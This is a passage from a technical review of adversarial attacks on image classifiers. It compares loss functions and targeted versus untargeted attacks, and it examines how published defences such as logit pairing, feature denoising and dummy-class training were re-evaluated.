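Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses on the first two models and the weakest on the rest. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy on the last model would report about 86% accuracy for a network with almost no robustness. The Atzmon model is the one whose vanished gradients Croce and Hein restored by dividing its scores by a constant. DLR was the safest single choice in their tests. When the best runs for each loss are compared, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. On models trained against L2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

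The size of the loss effect also depends on the optimiser. On a second model by Wang and Zhang, PGD without momentum left 61.9% accuracy under cross-entropy and 61.4% under DLR when the step was a tenth of the budget. When the step was twice the budget, the figures were 55.0% and 38.2%. A study that fixes one step size for all losses controls the computation, but that step size may hide or exaggerate the difference between the losses.

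### Several targets, and any error counts

AutoAttack mostly uses DLR in a targeted form. Simply replacing the best wrong score in the numerator with the target's score would sometimes leave the attacker without a gradient. For the tabby cat, "lorry" has the third-highest score, so the numerator would be −6.0 and the denominator 6.0. The ratio would then stay at exactly −1 for as long as "lorry" remained third. Croce and Hein therefore average the third and fourth scores in the denominator:

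targeted DLR = [z(t) − z(y)] / [q₁ − (q₃ + q₄)/2].

The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, using that class as the target. An image counts as misclassified if any run ends in a wrong label, even one that wasn't the target. The targets therefore only guide the search and do not create a goal mismatch.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted versions of APGD with DLR and of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the resulting accuracy for some of the models they tested, including ones from papers by Carmon and colleagues, Kim and Wang, and Engstrom and colleagues. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in ten classes.

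| Model | Untargeted DLR | Targeted DLR | Untargeted FAB | Targeted FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 60.64% | 59.54% | 60.62% | 60.12% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.28% | 45.41% | 44.75% |
| Alayrac and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.03% | 56.27% | 58.20% | 56.81% |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 48.41% | 35.93% | 38.88% | 35.41% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 32.0% | 27.7% | not run | 28.4% |
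| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.75% | 90.57% | 91.75% | 93.69% |

Targeted DLR gave lower accuracy on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. On the 24 CIFAR-10 models attacked at 8/255, the reduction ranged from 0.5 to 12.5 points, with a median of about 2.8.

The targeted attack could also take more steps per image, 900 against 500, because it had nine targets and the untargeted attack had five restarts, with 100 steps in each run. Other results in the same paper suggest that the extra runs explain little of the gap. On 16 of 25 CIFAR-10 models, going from one run of cross-entropy APGD to five lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points, and the largest reduction across all 25 was 3.9 points. Going from five runs to nine would presumably lower accuracy by less, although restarts might have a different effect with DLR.

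A weak untargeted loss explains more of the gap. On the Alayrac model, untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts reached 59.86%, so changing the loss without adding targets accounts for 2.2 of the 5.8 points between 62.03% and 56.27%. On the Kim and Wang model, which has the largest gap at 12.5 points, untargeted FAB had already reached 38.88%, so most of the gap comes from untargeted DLR performing poorly on that network. FAB gained much less from targets, with a median of about 0.4 points over the same 24 models, possibly because untargeted FAB already estimates the boundary with every wrong class at each step.

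On MNIST, targeted DLR was weaker than untargeted DLR on six of nine models, by up to 1.4 points. Its nine targets cover every wrong digit, so with a perfect search it would have done at least as well as the untargeted version, and these differences must come from imperfect search.

The full AutoAttack combines four attacks: untargeted APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with DLR, targeted FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It counts an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeds. On the second Wang and Zhang model, the attacks individually left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2% of images correctly classified, in that order. The combination left 29.4%, because some of the attacks succeeded on different images. On most conventional adversarially trained models, the combination adds very little. The Carmon model's accuracy, for example, was 59.54% under targeted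 APGD with DLR alone and 59.53% under the combination.

Combining attacks is more useful as protection against one of them failing. Across the 49 deterministic models in the main evaluation, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points worse than the best single attack, whereas cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse. Croce and Hein still kept an untargeted cross-entropy attack because it worked best on randomised defences, whose output for the same image varies from run to run. An image that the model only just misclassifies may be classified correctly on another run, so it helps to lower the model's confidence in the correct class as far as possible.

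### Why separate targets help the search

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had earlier proposed a design that controls computation better. Their attack, MultiTargeted, uses about as many restarts in total as an untargeted attack and divides them among the target classes. With 90 restarts on CIFAR-10, each of the nine wrong classes gets ten. Each run maximises one wrong class's score minus the correct class's score.

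They explain the advantage with a one-dimensional example, for which the numbers here are invented. The attacker can change a single input by any δ from −1 to 1. The first wrong class leads the correct class by −0.5 + 0.3δ, and the second by −0.5 − 0.7δ. The margin is the larger of these two leads.

If the untargeted attack starts at a positive δ, the first wrong class has the larger margin, so gradient ascent moves to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the prediction is still correct. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves to δ = −1, where the margin is +0.2 and the prediction is wrong. Both random starts are positive a quarter of the time, so the attack succeeds with probability 75%. MultiTargeted uses one of its two runs for each wrong class. The run for the second class moves to δ = −1 from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

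Gowal and colleagues repeated this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Untargeted PGD with two restarts found an adversarial example in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.4% of those where just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. MultiTargeted found one every time. The untargeted attack therefore does worst when few wrong classes are within reach, a situation one would expect with a good classifier.

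For linear models, MultiTargeted provably finds the best possible attack if it has at least one restart per wrong class and the allowed region is convex. The difference between two linear scores is itself linear, so gradient ascent on it cannot get stuck below its maximum. The margin, by contrast, is the largest of several such differences and can have more than one local maximum.

The proof does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD works better. In practice, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of the Mądry model for CIFAR-10 to 44.03%, which put it first on that model's public leaderboard. It reduced the accuracy of the Mądry model for MNIST to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned untargeted PGD reduced it further, to 88.21%. This matches the reversal that Croce and Hein later found on MNIST.

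Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks*, ran untargeted attacks on 19 robust deep networks for CIFAR-10, using APGD with DLR, and recorded which wrong label each image received. Most errors fell within a few pairs of classes, such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. Of all possible combinations of true class and wrong class, 17% occurred at least once on CIFAR-100 and 1.4% on ImageNet, where the test set was large enough to have produced 7.2%.

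Errors concentrated in a few classes don't alone prove that the attacks missed anything, since the nearest wrong class to a cat may usually be "dog". Schwinn and colleagues therefore built a loss, Jitter, that encourages more varied errors. It rescales the scores to a fixed range, converts them to probabilities and adds random noise at every step. The attacker then maximises the distance between these noisy probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

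In the same 100-step APGD, Jitter gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on 29 of 30 models, usually by at most a point or two compared with the strongest of the three. The gap was much larger on a model by Jin and Rinard, where accuracy was 52.3% under cross-entropy, 47.8% under the margin, 21.3% under DLR and 7.6% under Jitter. In a test that changed one component at a time on that model, rescaling the scores lowered accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.3% to 18.3%, switching to the distance loss lowered it by another 0.2 points, and adding noise brought it down to 7.5%. Adding noise to DLR lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 7.6%.

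Schwinn and colleagues report that the DLR loss with five restarts of 200 steps still did worse on the CIFAR-10 models than the Jitter loss with 100 steps, a tenth of the computation. However, Jitter had the advantage that they tuned its noise level for each model on a batch of 100 images. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reaching more classes, because noise both makes the errors more varied and helps the search escape local maxima, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

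### When the attack has to reach one particular class

Other experiments count a targeted attack as successful only if it reaches the chosen class. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet models, using up to 1,000 test images and leaving out those a model already misclassified. One of their attacks, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. When they aimed it at a random class, it reached that class less than 3% of the time in every setting.

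With larger budgets, the untargeted single-step attack succeeded more often, but the targeted one succeeded less often. This is probably because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to where a distant class lies, so a longer step lands further from that class. With only ten smaller steps, the targeted attack had a high success rate on all 18 models. The 3% figure therefore reflects the use of a single step far more than the robustness of the networks.

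Su and colleagues also varied the Carlini and Wagner attack's confidence setting, κ, which is the lead in score that the target class must have over every other class. With κ at 0, the attack reached its target almost every time on nearly all the models. With κ at 40, its success rate on one small network was close to zero, although that network was among the easiest to fool when they measured the size of the change required. Some networks produce scores over a narrower range than others, so a lead of 40 is harder to reach on them whether or not they are robust.

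Distances allow a cleaner comparison between causing any error and causing a chosen one. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, developed an attack that starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image. They ran untargeted and targeted versions on six models. On the Mądry model for CIFAR-10, the median L2 distance the attack found was 0.72 for any error and 1.16 for a chosen class. With a budget of 0.9, it would therefore cause an error on more than half the images but reach its target class on fewer than half.

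Across the six models, the targeted distance was between 1.4 and 5.7 times the untargeted one. It was about three times as large on an undefended ImageNet network (0.40 compared with 0.13). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found only a slight difference in their comparison of L2 distortion.

Brendel and colleagues tested untargeted and targeted L∞ attacks at different budgets, so the accuracies they report can't be used to measure the effect of changing the attack's goal. Their attack left the Mądry model with 57.0% accuracy in the untargeted table, where the budget was 0.03, and 37.6% in the targeted table, where it was 0.06. They designed the tables to compare attacks with the same goal, and chose budgets that would bring accuracy to roughly 50% in each table.

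### The size and cost of the gap in 2026

In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) tried to get the benefit of several targets from a single untargeted run by switching between losses during its 100 steps, with no restarts. On all 25 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tested, this was stronger than using a single loss. They found that switching leads the search through more distant points, so it covers more of the allowed region.

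*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) measures both accuracy and running time. Its simplest hybrid uses cross-entropy in APGD's short initial phase and DLR for the main search. A second version adds a few early steps that push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest score. The table gives results for networks of one architecture, using 100 steps and one restart. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The times, in seconds, are for untargeted and targeted DLR.

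| Dataset and norm | Cross-entropy | Untargeted DLR | Second hybrid | Targeted DLR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 276 / 1,938 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 216 / 1,241 |
| SVHN, L∞ | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 739 / 4,965 |
| TinyImageNet, L∞ | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 647 / 3,294 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.45% | 83.86% | 83.65% | 83.63% | 289 / 2,339 |

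Across the eight networks, including three larger ones that the table leaves out, accuracy was 0.2 to 2.2 points lower under targeted DLR than under untargeted DLR, and the targeted attack took five to eight times as long. Because the untargeted attack had only one run, this comparison confounds the objective with the amount of computation even more than the one by Croce and Hein. The second hybrid is a better test of the objective because it took about the same time as untargeted DLR. It gave accuracy 0.2 to 1.5 points lower than untargeted DLR, and on seven of the eight networks its result was within 0.2 points of targeted DLR. An untargeted attack with better-chosen early steps could therefore achieve most of the apparent advantage of targeting.

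The order of the losses also matters, since starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy was consistently weaker than the reverse. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not report the variation between repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise, but both hybrids improved on untargeted DLR in every setting.

They also tested four models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, and gave the untargeted attacks five restarts. Targeted DLR then took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as untargeted DLR, and the models' accuracy under it was still 0.4 to 1.3 points lower. The second hybrid reduced that gap to less than 0.2 points on all four models.

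## Published defences re-examined

A defence's reported accuracy can fall on re-examination because the new attack has a better objective, optimises the same objective more thoroughly, or both. Adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence for ImageNet, shows why it matters which cause is responsible. Its original evaluation had a goal mismatch, but its accuracy collapsed mainly because the original attacks took too few steps.

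### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training. For each training image, the network computes class scores for the clean version x and for an adversarial version x + δ, and the penalty grows as the two sets of scores move apart:

training loss = J + λ · D[z(x), z(x + δ)], averaged over the batch.

J is the ordinary loss on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, D is an L2 loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training rewards only the right label on both versions of an image, while the penalty also rewards giving the two versions similar scores for each class.

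Kannan and colleagues' main claim concerned ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. With logit pairing, their network kept 27.9% top-1 and 55.4% top-5 accuracy, compared with 3.9% and 10.3% for their adversarial training without it. These were the lowest accuracies across eight attacks, some with a single step and others with up to ten. Every attack aimed at either a random class or the least likely class, but the metric counted any wrong label as an error. The team also used targeted attacks to make their training examples.

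Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. When the attack aimed for randomly chosen labels at the same budget, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave 98.6% the target label. The remaining 0.8% must have received some other wrong label. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

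The original 27.9% and the new 0.6% are both accuracies under targeted attack at 16/255, so the goal mismatch cannot explain the drop. Switching to an untargeted attack lowered accuracy by only another half a percentage point. Engstrom and colleagues found that the number of attack steps mattered much more. Increasing it from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code reduced accuracy significantly, and their own attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. The loss around test images was sometimes bumpier for the paired network than for an undefended one. The attack took longer to converge on the paired network, but both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy.

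Kannan and colleagues told the team that the paper's results came from different, unreleased models, which weakens this comparison. The released network was also trained differently from the recipe that the paper mainly recommended. Its training used adversarial images only in the pairing penalty and computed the ordinary loss on clean images alone. The 0.6% result shows that this version of pairing gave almost no robustness, but it is only indirect evidence about the network that scored 27.9%.

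In a second re-examination, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of the defence: another released model, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, and several they trained themselves. They attacked each model with random targets and with least-likely targets, again at 16/255. The table compares a ten-step attack with their strongest one, which took 400 larger steps and restarted 100 times. "Half" and "all" are the share of training images that were adversarial.

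| Model | Random target, 10 steps | Random target, strongest | Least likely, 10 steps | Least likely, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 31.8% | 3.6% | 38.3% | 4.2% |
| Half, untargeted | 23.1% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% |
| Half, least-likely targets | 25.1% | 9.4% | 29.8% | 13.3% |
| Half, least-likely targets, with pairing | 26.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 17.4% |
| All, least-likely targets | 25.5% | 16.3% | 28.9% | 21.8% |
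| All, least-likely targets, with pairing | 25.4% | 16.5% | 27.6% | 19.7% |

On the released model, the stronger search lowered accuracy by 28 points with random targets and 34 points with least-likely targets. Under the stronger search, the choice of target changed accuracy by only 0.6 points. The fourth row is closer to the recommended recipe, and its accuracy under random targets fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. Pairing still added about four points over the third row. When all the training images were adversarial, pairing added only 0.2 points under random targets, and clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

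The choice of target matters on the models that keep some robustness. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 3.2 to 5.5 points higher with least-likely targets than with random targets on the four models that Mosbach and colleagues trained with least-likely targets. On the model trained with untargeted attacks, it was 2.4 points lower with least-likely targets. A network may resist the kind of attack used in its training better than other kinds.

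This can affect rankings. The second model leads the fifth by 1.6 points under random targets and trails it by 6.3 under least-likely targets. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so the 1.6-point lead could be sampling noise, but the swing of almost eight points between the two tests is less likely to be.

Engstrom and colleagues had also objected to training on targeted examples, because the original theory of adversarial training assumes an untargeted attacker. Mosbach and colleagues report that untargeted training improves accuracy under attack. Their results support this when half the training images were clean, with 17.9% accuracy for untargeted training and 9.4% for random targets. When all the images were adversarial, untargeted training gave 12.5% and least-likely targets gave 16.3%. That untargeted network reached only 19.6% accuracy on clean images, so its training had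 probably gone badly for other reasons.

Two methods from the original paper that need less computation failed even though the attacks on them had the right goal. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for random pairs of clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On MNIST, an untargeted attack with 40 steps left 70.6% accuracy on a network that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing. An untargeted attack with larger steps, 200 steps per run and 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 5.0%. The weaker attack therefore overstated accuracy by more than 65 points, even though the attack and the reported errors were both untargeted.

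### The case for targeted attacks on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues justified using targeted attacks by citing a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for the view that accuracy under targeted attack is a much more meaningful metric on ImageNet. An untargeted attack might succeed merely by swapping two very similar dog breeds.

Engstrom and colleagues, including Athalye himself, replied that this recommendation does not apply to showing that a defence is secure, because robustness to targeted attacks alone is the weaker claim.

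Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They write in a footnote that most papers report whichever result makes their own claim stronger, so papers that propose attacks use targeted ones and papers that propose defences use untargeted ones. The ImageNet evaluation of logit pairing did not follow this convention.

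The concern about dog breeds is reasonable, since a user may not care whether a photo app confuses two kinds of terrier, but a random-target attack scored by ordinary accuracy doesn't address it. If the attack pushes a terrier towards "lorry" and the image ends up labelled as another terrier, the metric still counts an error. The attack only makes such errors less likely, and it leaves untested nearly all the classes that look nothing like a terrier.

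A metric that ignored harmless confusions would first have to define them. Let G be the set of labels that would be acceptable for an image, such as all terriers. A harmful error then occurs when some class outside G outscores every class inside it:

max over t outside G of z(t) > max over k in G of z(k).

An attack on this metric would increase the difference between the two sides and could use any class outside G, so it would be an untargeted attack on a coarser set of labels. Top-5 accuracy is a rough substitute, but it allows any four other classes to rank above the correct one, whether or not they resemble it.

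In other settings, a targeted attack makes more sense, and the metric can match it. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied detects adversarial audio in speech recognition. Untargeted attacks on speech typically cause only misspellings, so the researchers designed their attack to make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. They reported how much the attack had to change the audio to produce that phrase and evade the detector. The median change was 46 on a 16-bit audio scale, slightly above the 41 needed without the defence, and the attack succeeded on every recording.

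### Feature denoising and free adversarial training

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, followed the ImageNet protocol of the logit pairing paper. They had noticed that a small change to an image's pixels produces a lot of activity in irrelevant parts of a network's internal feature maps. Their defence adds four blocks to the network to smooth these maps. In the best version, each block computes a weighted average of the features at all positions for each position, passes the result through a learned layer, and adds it to the original features. They trained the whole network on adversarial images from 30-step targeted attacks.

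In the main test, the attacker knew the whole network, chose a target class uniformly at random for each image, and could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a 256-level scale. Xie and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy under this targeted attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, "regardless of its targets". The table gives the results for the 152-layer network with and without denoising blocks.

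| Measurement | Without denoising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| Accuracy, 10-step targeted attack | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy, 2,000-step targeted attack | 39.2% | 42.6% |

This attack searched far more thoroughly than the ten-step one used for logit pairing. Xie and colleagues also found that it gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running it for longer is unlikely to make accuracy collapse. That finding doesn't cover untargeted attacks, which could still push accuracy well below 42.6% if many images have a wrong class nearby.

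The network without denoising blocks reached 52.5% under ten attack steps, which accounts for most of the improvement over logit pairing's 27.9%, although it also differed from the earlier system in architecture and training. Denoising added 3.2 points under ten steps and 3.4 under 2,000, close to its 3.0-point gain on clean images. Relative to clean accuracy, the 2,000-step attack reduced accuracy by about 35% with denoising and 37% without it. The blocks therefore seem to have improved the network's classification overall, with a smaller effect on its resistance to attack.

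The same paper reports results against attackers who could not see inside the network. A 2018 competition used 48 unknown attacks and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled every attacked version correctly. An entry using the method won with 50.6% of images correct, and the runner-up had 40.8%. But when Xie and colleagues ran a 100-step targeted attack with full access to this network, its ImageNet accuracy was 40.4%, even though the attack had half the competition's budget. The datasets differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that 48 attacks without access to the network can find fewer errors than one with access.

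In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) used untargeted attacks for both training and evaluation. They mainly wanted to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. The standard method computes several gradients to alter each image and then another to update the network. Their method uses each backward pass for both purposes. It repeats each batch of images m times in a row so that the attack can build up over several steps, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset.

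On CIFAR-10, the network trained with m = 8 had 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% accuracy under a 20-step untargeted attack with ten restarts. Training took 785 minutes. Conventional adversarial training with seven-step attacks took 5,418 minutes and gave 87.25% and 45.53%. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the m = 8 network with both cross-entropy and a margin loss, using up to 100 steps, and the results differed by well under a percentage point. They also trained an ImageNet network in about two days on four graphics processors, whereas the logit pairing team had used 53 and the denoising team 128.

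The ImageNet network kept 40% accuracy under untargeted PGD, and the paper describes its results as competitive with those of the two earlier defences. The reported accuracies alone can't support that comparison. At the same budget, 40% under an untargeted attack would be a stronger result than 42.6% under a random-target attack, unless the second network's accuracy fell by less than 2.6 points under an untargeted attack. If the 40% was measured at a smaller budget, it could be the weaker result. A fair ranking would require testing both networks under both attacks at the same budget.

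The guarantee of a certified defence covers every wrong class, so it does not depend on the choice of target. Shafahi and colleagues cite a certified defence by Cohen and colleagues that guarantees 12% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 3. That radius covers a change of about 2/255 to every pixel value, an eighth of the change allowed in the logit pairing and denoising papers.

### Losses that do not match the defence's decision

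An untargeted attack can still optimise the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences in their study, almost all of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. They distinguish a loss that is hard to optimise from an inconsistent one, which even a perfect optimiser could maximise without producing a successful attack.

The clearest examples come from a defence by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde. It adds a detector for each class, trained to give low scores to adversarial images from the other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts a label, and the defence uses only that label's detector, rejecting the image if the score is too low. A successful attack must therefore make the classifier predict a wrong label and get a high score from that label's detector.

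The original attack first looked for a wrong label and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. Suppose an altered image of a cat is now labelled "dog", its "dog" detector score is −3, its "lorry" detector score is −1, and the defence accepts scores above zero. The attack will raise the "lorry" score because it is higher. Even if that score passes zero, the defence still rejects the image, because it checks only the "dog" detector.

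Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class t in turn. They raised the classifier's score for t until t was the predicted label, then raised the detector score for the same t. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 30% to 11%.

The defence's second version has no separate classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack again raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it ignored the correct class's score. Adding 10 to every detector score would therefore increase the attack's loss by 10 without changing the prediction. The new attack raised the target class's score relative to the highest score among the other classes, and lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so extra computation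 probably doesn't explain most of either fall.

A defence by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann rejects an image if adding random noise changes its class scores in an unusual way. Standard PGD makes the network abnormally confident in a wrong label, which the defence detects. An attack that minimises the change is also caught, because its images lie so close to a class boundary that noise moves them back across it. This is a goal mismatch, because both attacks aim only for a wrong label, while the metric requires one that also passes the test.

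Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by matching the scores of an ordinary image from another class. If x* is that image and z gives the classifier's scores, the attack minimises ‖z(x + δ) − z(x*)‖². The classifier is then about as confident on the altered image as on a normal one. The paper that proposed the defence claimed a detection rate of 71.4% for attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the altered images, or none when the attack also averaged over random noise.

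Pang and colleagues changed the loss used in training. Their network converts an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed centre is nearest. The negative squared distances to these centres are extreme when used as class scores, with the best near 0 and the rest near −200, so attacks using cross-entropy work poorly. These attacks left 24% accuracy, and dividing the scores by a large constant reduced it to 18%. Moving the features directly towards each wrong class's centre left under 0.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

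An attack with an inconsistent loss can still be strong. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of their probabilities. Suppose two networks give "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the third gives "dog" 1.0. The average favours "dog" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the vote is still two to one for "cat". The team knew about this flaw and tried the simple loss anyway. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not need a better loss.

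The norm in the attack can also differ from the norm in the metric. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero. Its original evaluation measured accuracy within an L∞ budget, but some of the attacks it used minimise L2 distance. Such attacks should leave much higher accuracy than attacks designed for L∞, because minimising L2 distance does not specifically keep the largest pixel change small. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of attack often left accuracies within a few points of each other, which suggests that the L∞ attacks were weak too.

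The main problem was the search for adversarial examples, because tiny changes to an image made this network's scores jump and the gradient at any one point was of little use. The team estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 random perturbations at each step, and accuracy on the adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Sometimes the original loss did not need changing. The original evaluation of an ensemble that Pang and colleagues trained to make diverse predictions stopped too early, as with logit pairing. Tripling the step size of the original PGD attack reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps reduced accuracy to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. An attack that follows the decision boundary then reduced it to zero.

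Across these cases, the inconsistent losses inflated reported accuracy by roughly 20 points, while weak searches inflated it by as much as 50. The sample is too small and selective to estimate how common each problem is. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and several had more than one flaw.

### Dummy classes that count as correct

Tramèr and colleagues warn that automated attacks cannot replace attacks designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defences they examined, and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. They also argue informally that someone can build a defence that stops any given fixed attack without being robust. A defence based on dummy classes later came close to doing this.

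In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a network should have to treat a clean image and its adversarial version as the same class. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four established methods and attacked each with ten-step PGD. On more than 80% of test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed. Wang and colleagues concluded that the shared training objective was too strict for some images and that enforcing it reduced clean accuracy.

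DUCAT doubles the number of outputs by adding a dummy class for each of the K real classes. In training, a clean image of a cat has "cat" as its main label and "dummy cat" as its secondary one, and an adversarial image of a cat has the two labels swapped. When the network is in use, a simple rule converts any dummy prediction into the matching real class, so both "cat" and "dummy cat" count as correct for a picture of a cat.

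Wang and colleagues suggest that the conversion rule further weakens real attackers because gradients do not flow through it. But the rule only subtracts K from the number of a dummy class, so an attacker who knows the defence can easily account for it.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, show that standard losses do not take it into account. A standard untargeted attack succeeds when any other output outscores the correct class y. With dummy classes, a real error requires more:

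max over i outside {y, y + K} of z(i) > max[z(y), z(y + K)].

This condition has the same form as the one for harmful errors among dog breeds, with the correct class and its dummy as the acceptable set G. A standard attack can meet its own condition by raising the score of the paired dummy class, and the final label will still be correct. This is therefore a goal mismatch, even though the attack is untargeted.

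The gradient can strongly favour the harmless output. Suppose the scores are 4.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dummy cat" and 2.0 for "dog", and the other outputs are negligible. The probabilities are then about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so an untargeted cross-entropy step on "cat" has a weight of −0.43 on "cat", +0.35 on "dummy cat" and +0.08 on "dog". More than four-fifths of the upward push goes to "dummy cat", which still counts as correct. The margin loss is worse here because it raises only the highest competing score, that of "dummy cat".

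DAWA combines two cross-entropy losses, one for the correct class and one for its dummy:

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + exp[−c(z(y) − z(y + K))]).

The attack maximises this sum, so it works against both outputs and puts more weight on whichever has the higher score. The constant c controls how sharply the weight shifts. The attack also divides all scores by the gap between the top two, which prevents the gradient from vanishing through rounding. With c = 2, close to the best setting in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the weights in the example become about −0.02 on "cat", −0.01 on "dummy cat" and +0.03 on "dog". The attack now pushes up only "dog", the output that would cause a real error. The weights are small, but the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

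Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT with three training methods at a budget of 8/255. PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training, MART gives special treatment to images the network misclassifies, and Consistency-AT encourages similar predictions on adversarial examples from different versions of an image. The first three attacks in the table and the basic DAWA attack used 100 steps, with the same step-size schedule and momentum. "Scaled" is cross-entropy with the scores divided by the top-two gap. The last column is DAWA with targeted runs added, for 1,000 steps in total.

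| Model with DUCAT | Clean | Cross-entropy | Scaled | Margin | AutoAttack | DAWA | DAWA with targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-10 | 88.81% | 62.71% | 65.14% | 73.03% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| MART, CIFAR-10 | 80.65% | 57.81% | 56.76% | 58.23% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 63.80% | 66.59% | 74.90% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| PGD-AT, CIFAR-100 | 70.71% | 29.56% | 28.54% | 48.60% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
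| MART, CIFAR-100 | 56.73% | 34.32% | 29.44% | 29.66% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| Consistency-AT, CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 30.73% | 30.30% | 49.95% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

The first model's accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. The caption of the paper's opening figure gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the same comparison, but the abstract and the full results both give the higher pair. The AutoAttack accuracy must have been calculated after applying the conversion rule, because otherwise every image assigned to a dummy class would count as an error, and accuracy would look too low instead of too high.

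The best evidence that the objective caused the fall comes from comparing the scaled cross-entropy attack with basic DAWA. The two attacks use the same scaling, number of steps and step sizes, and differ mainly in whether the loss includes the dummy class. Their results differ by 33 points on the first model, 16 on the second and 33 on the third. More computation does not explain the gap, since DAWA passed AutoAttack's result on the first model after three steps, while AutoAttack used 4,900. The margin loss also did about ten points worse than cross-entropy on the first and third models, as expected if it was raising the dummy class.

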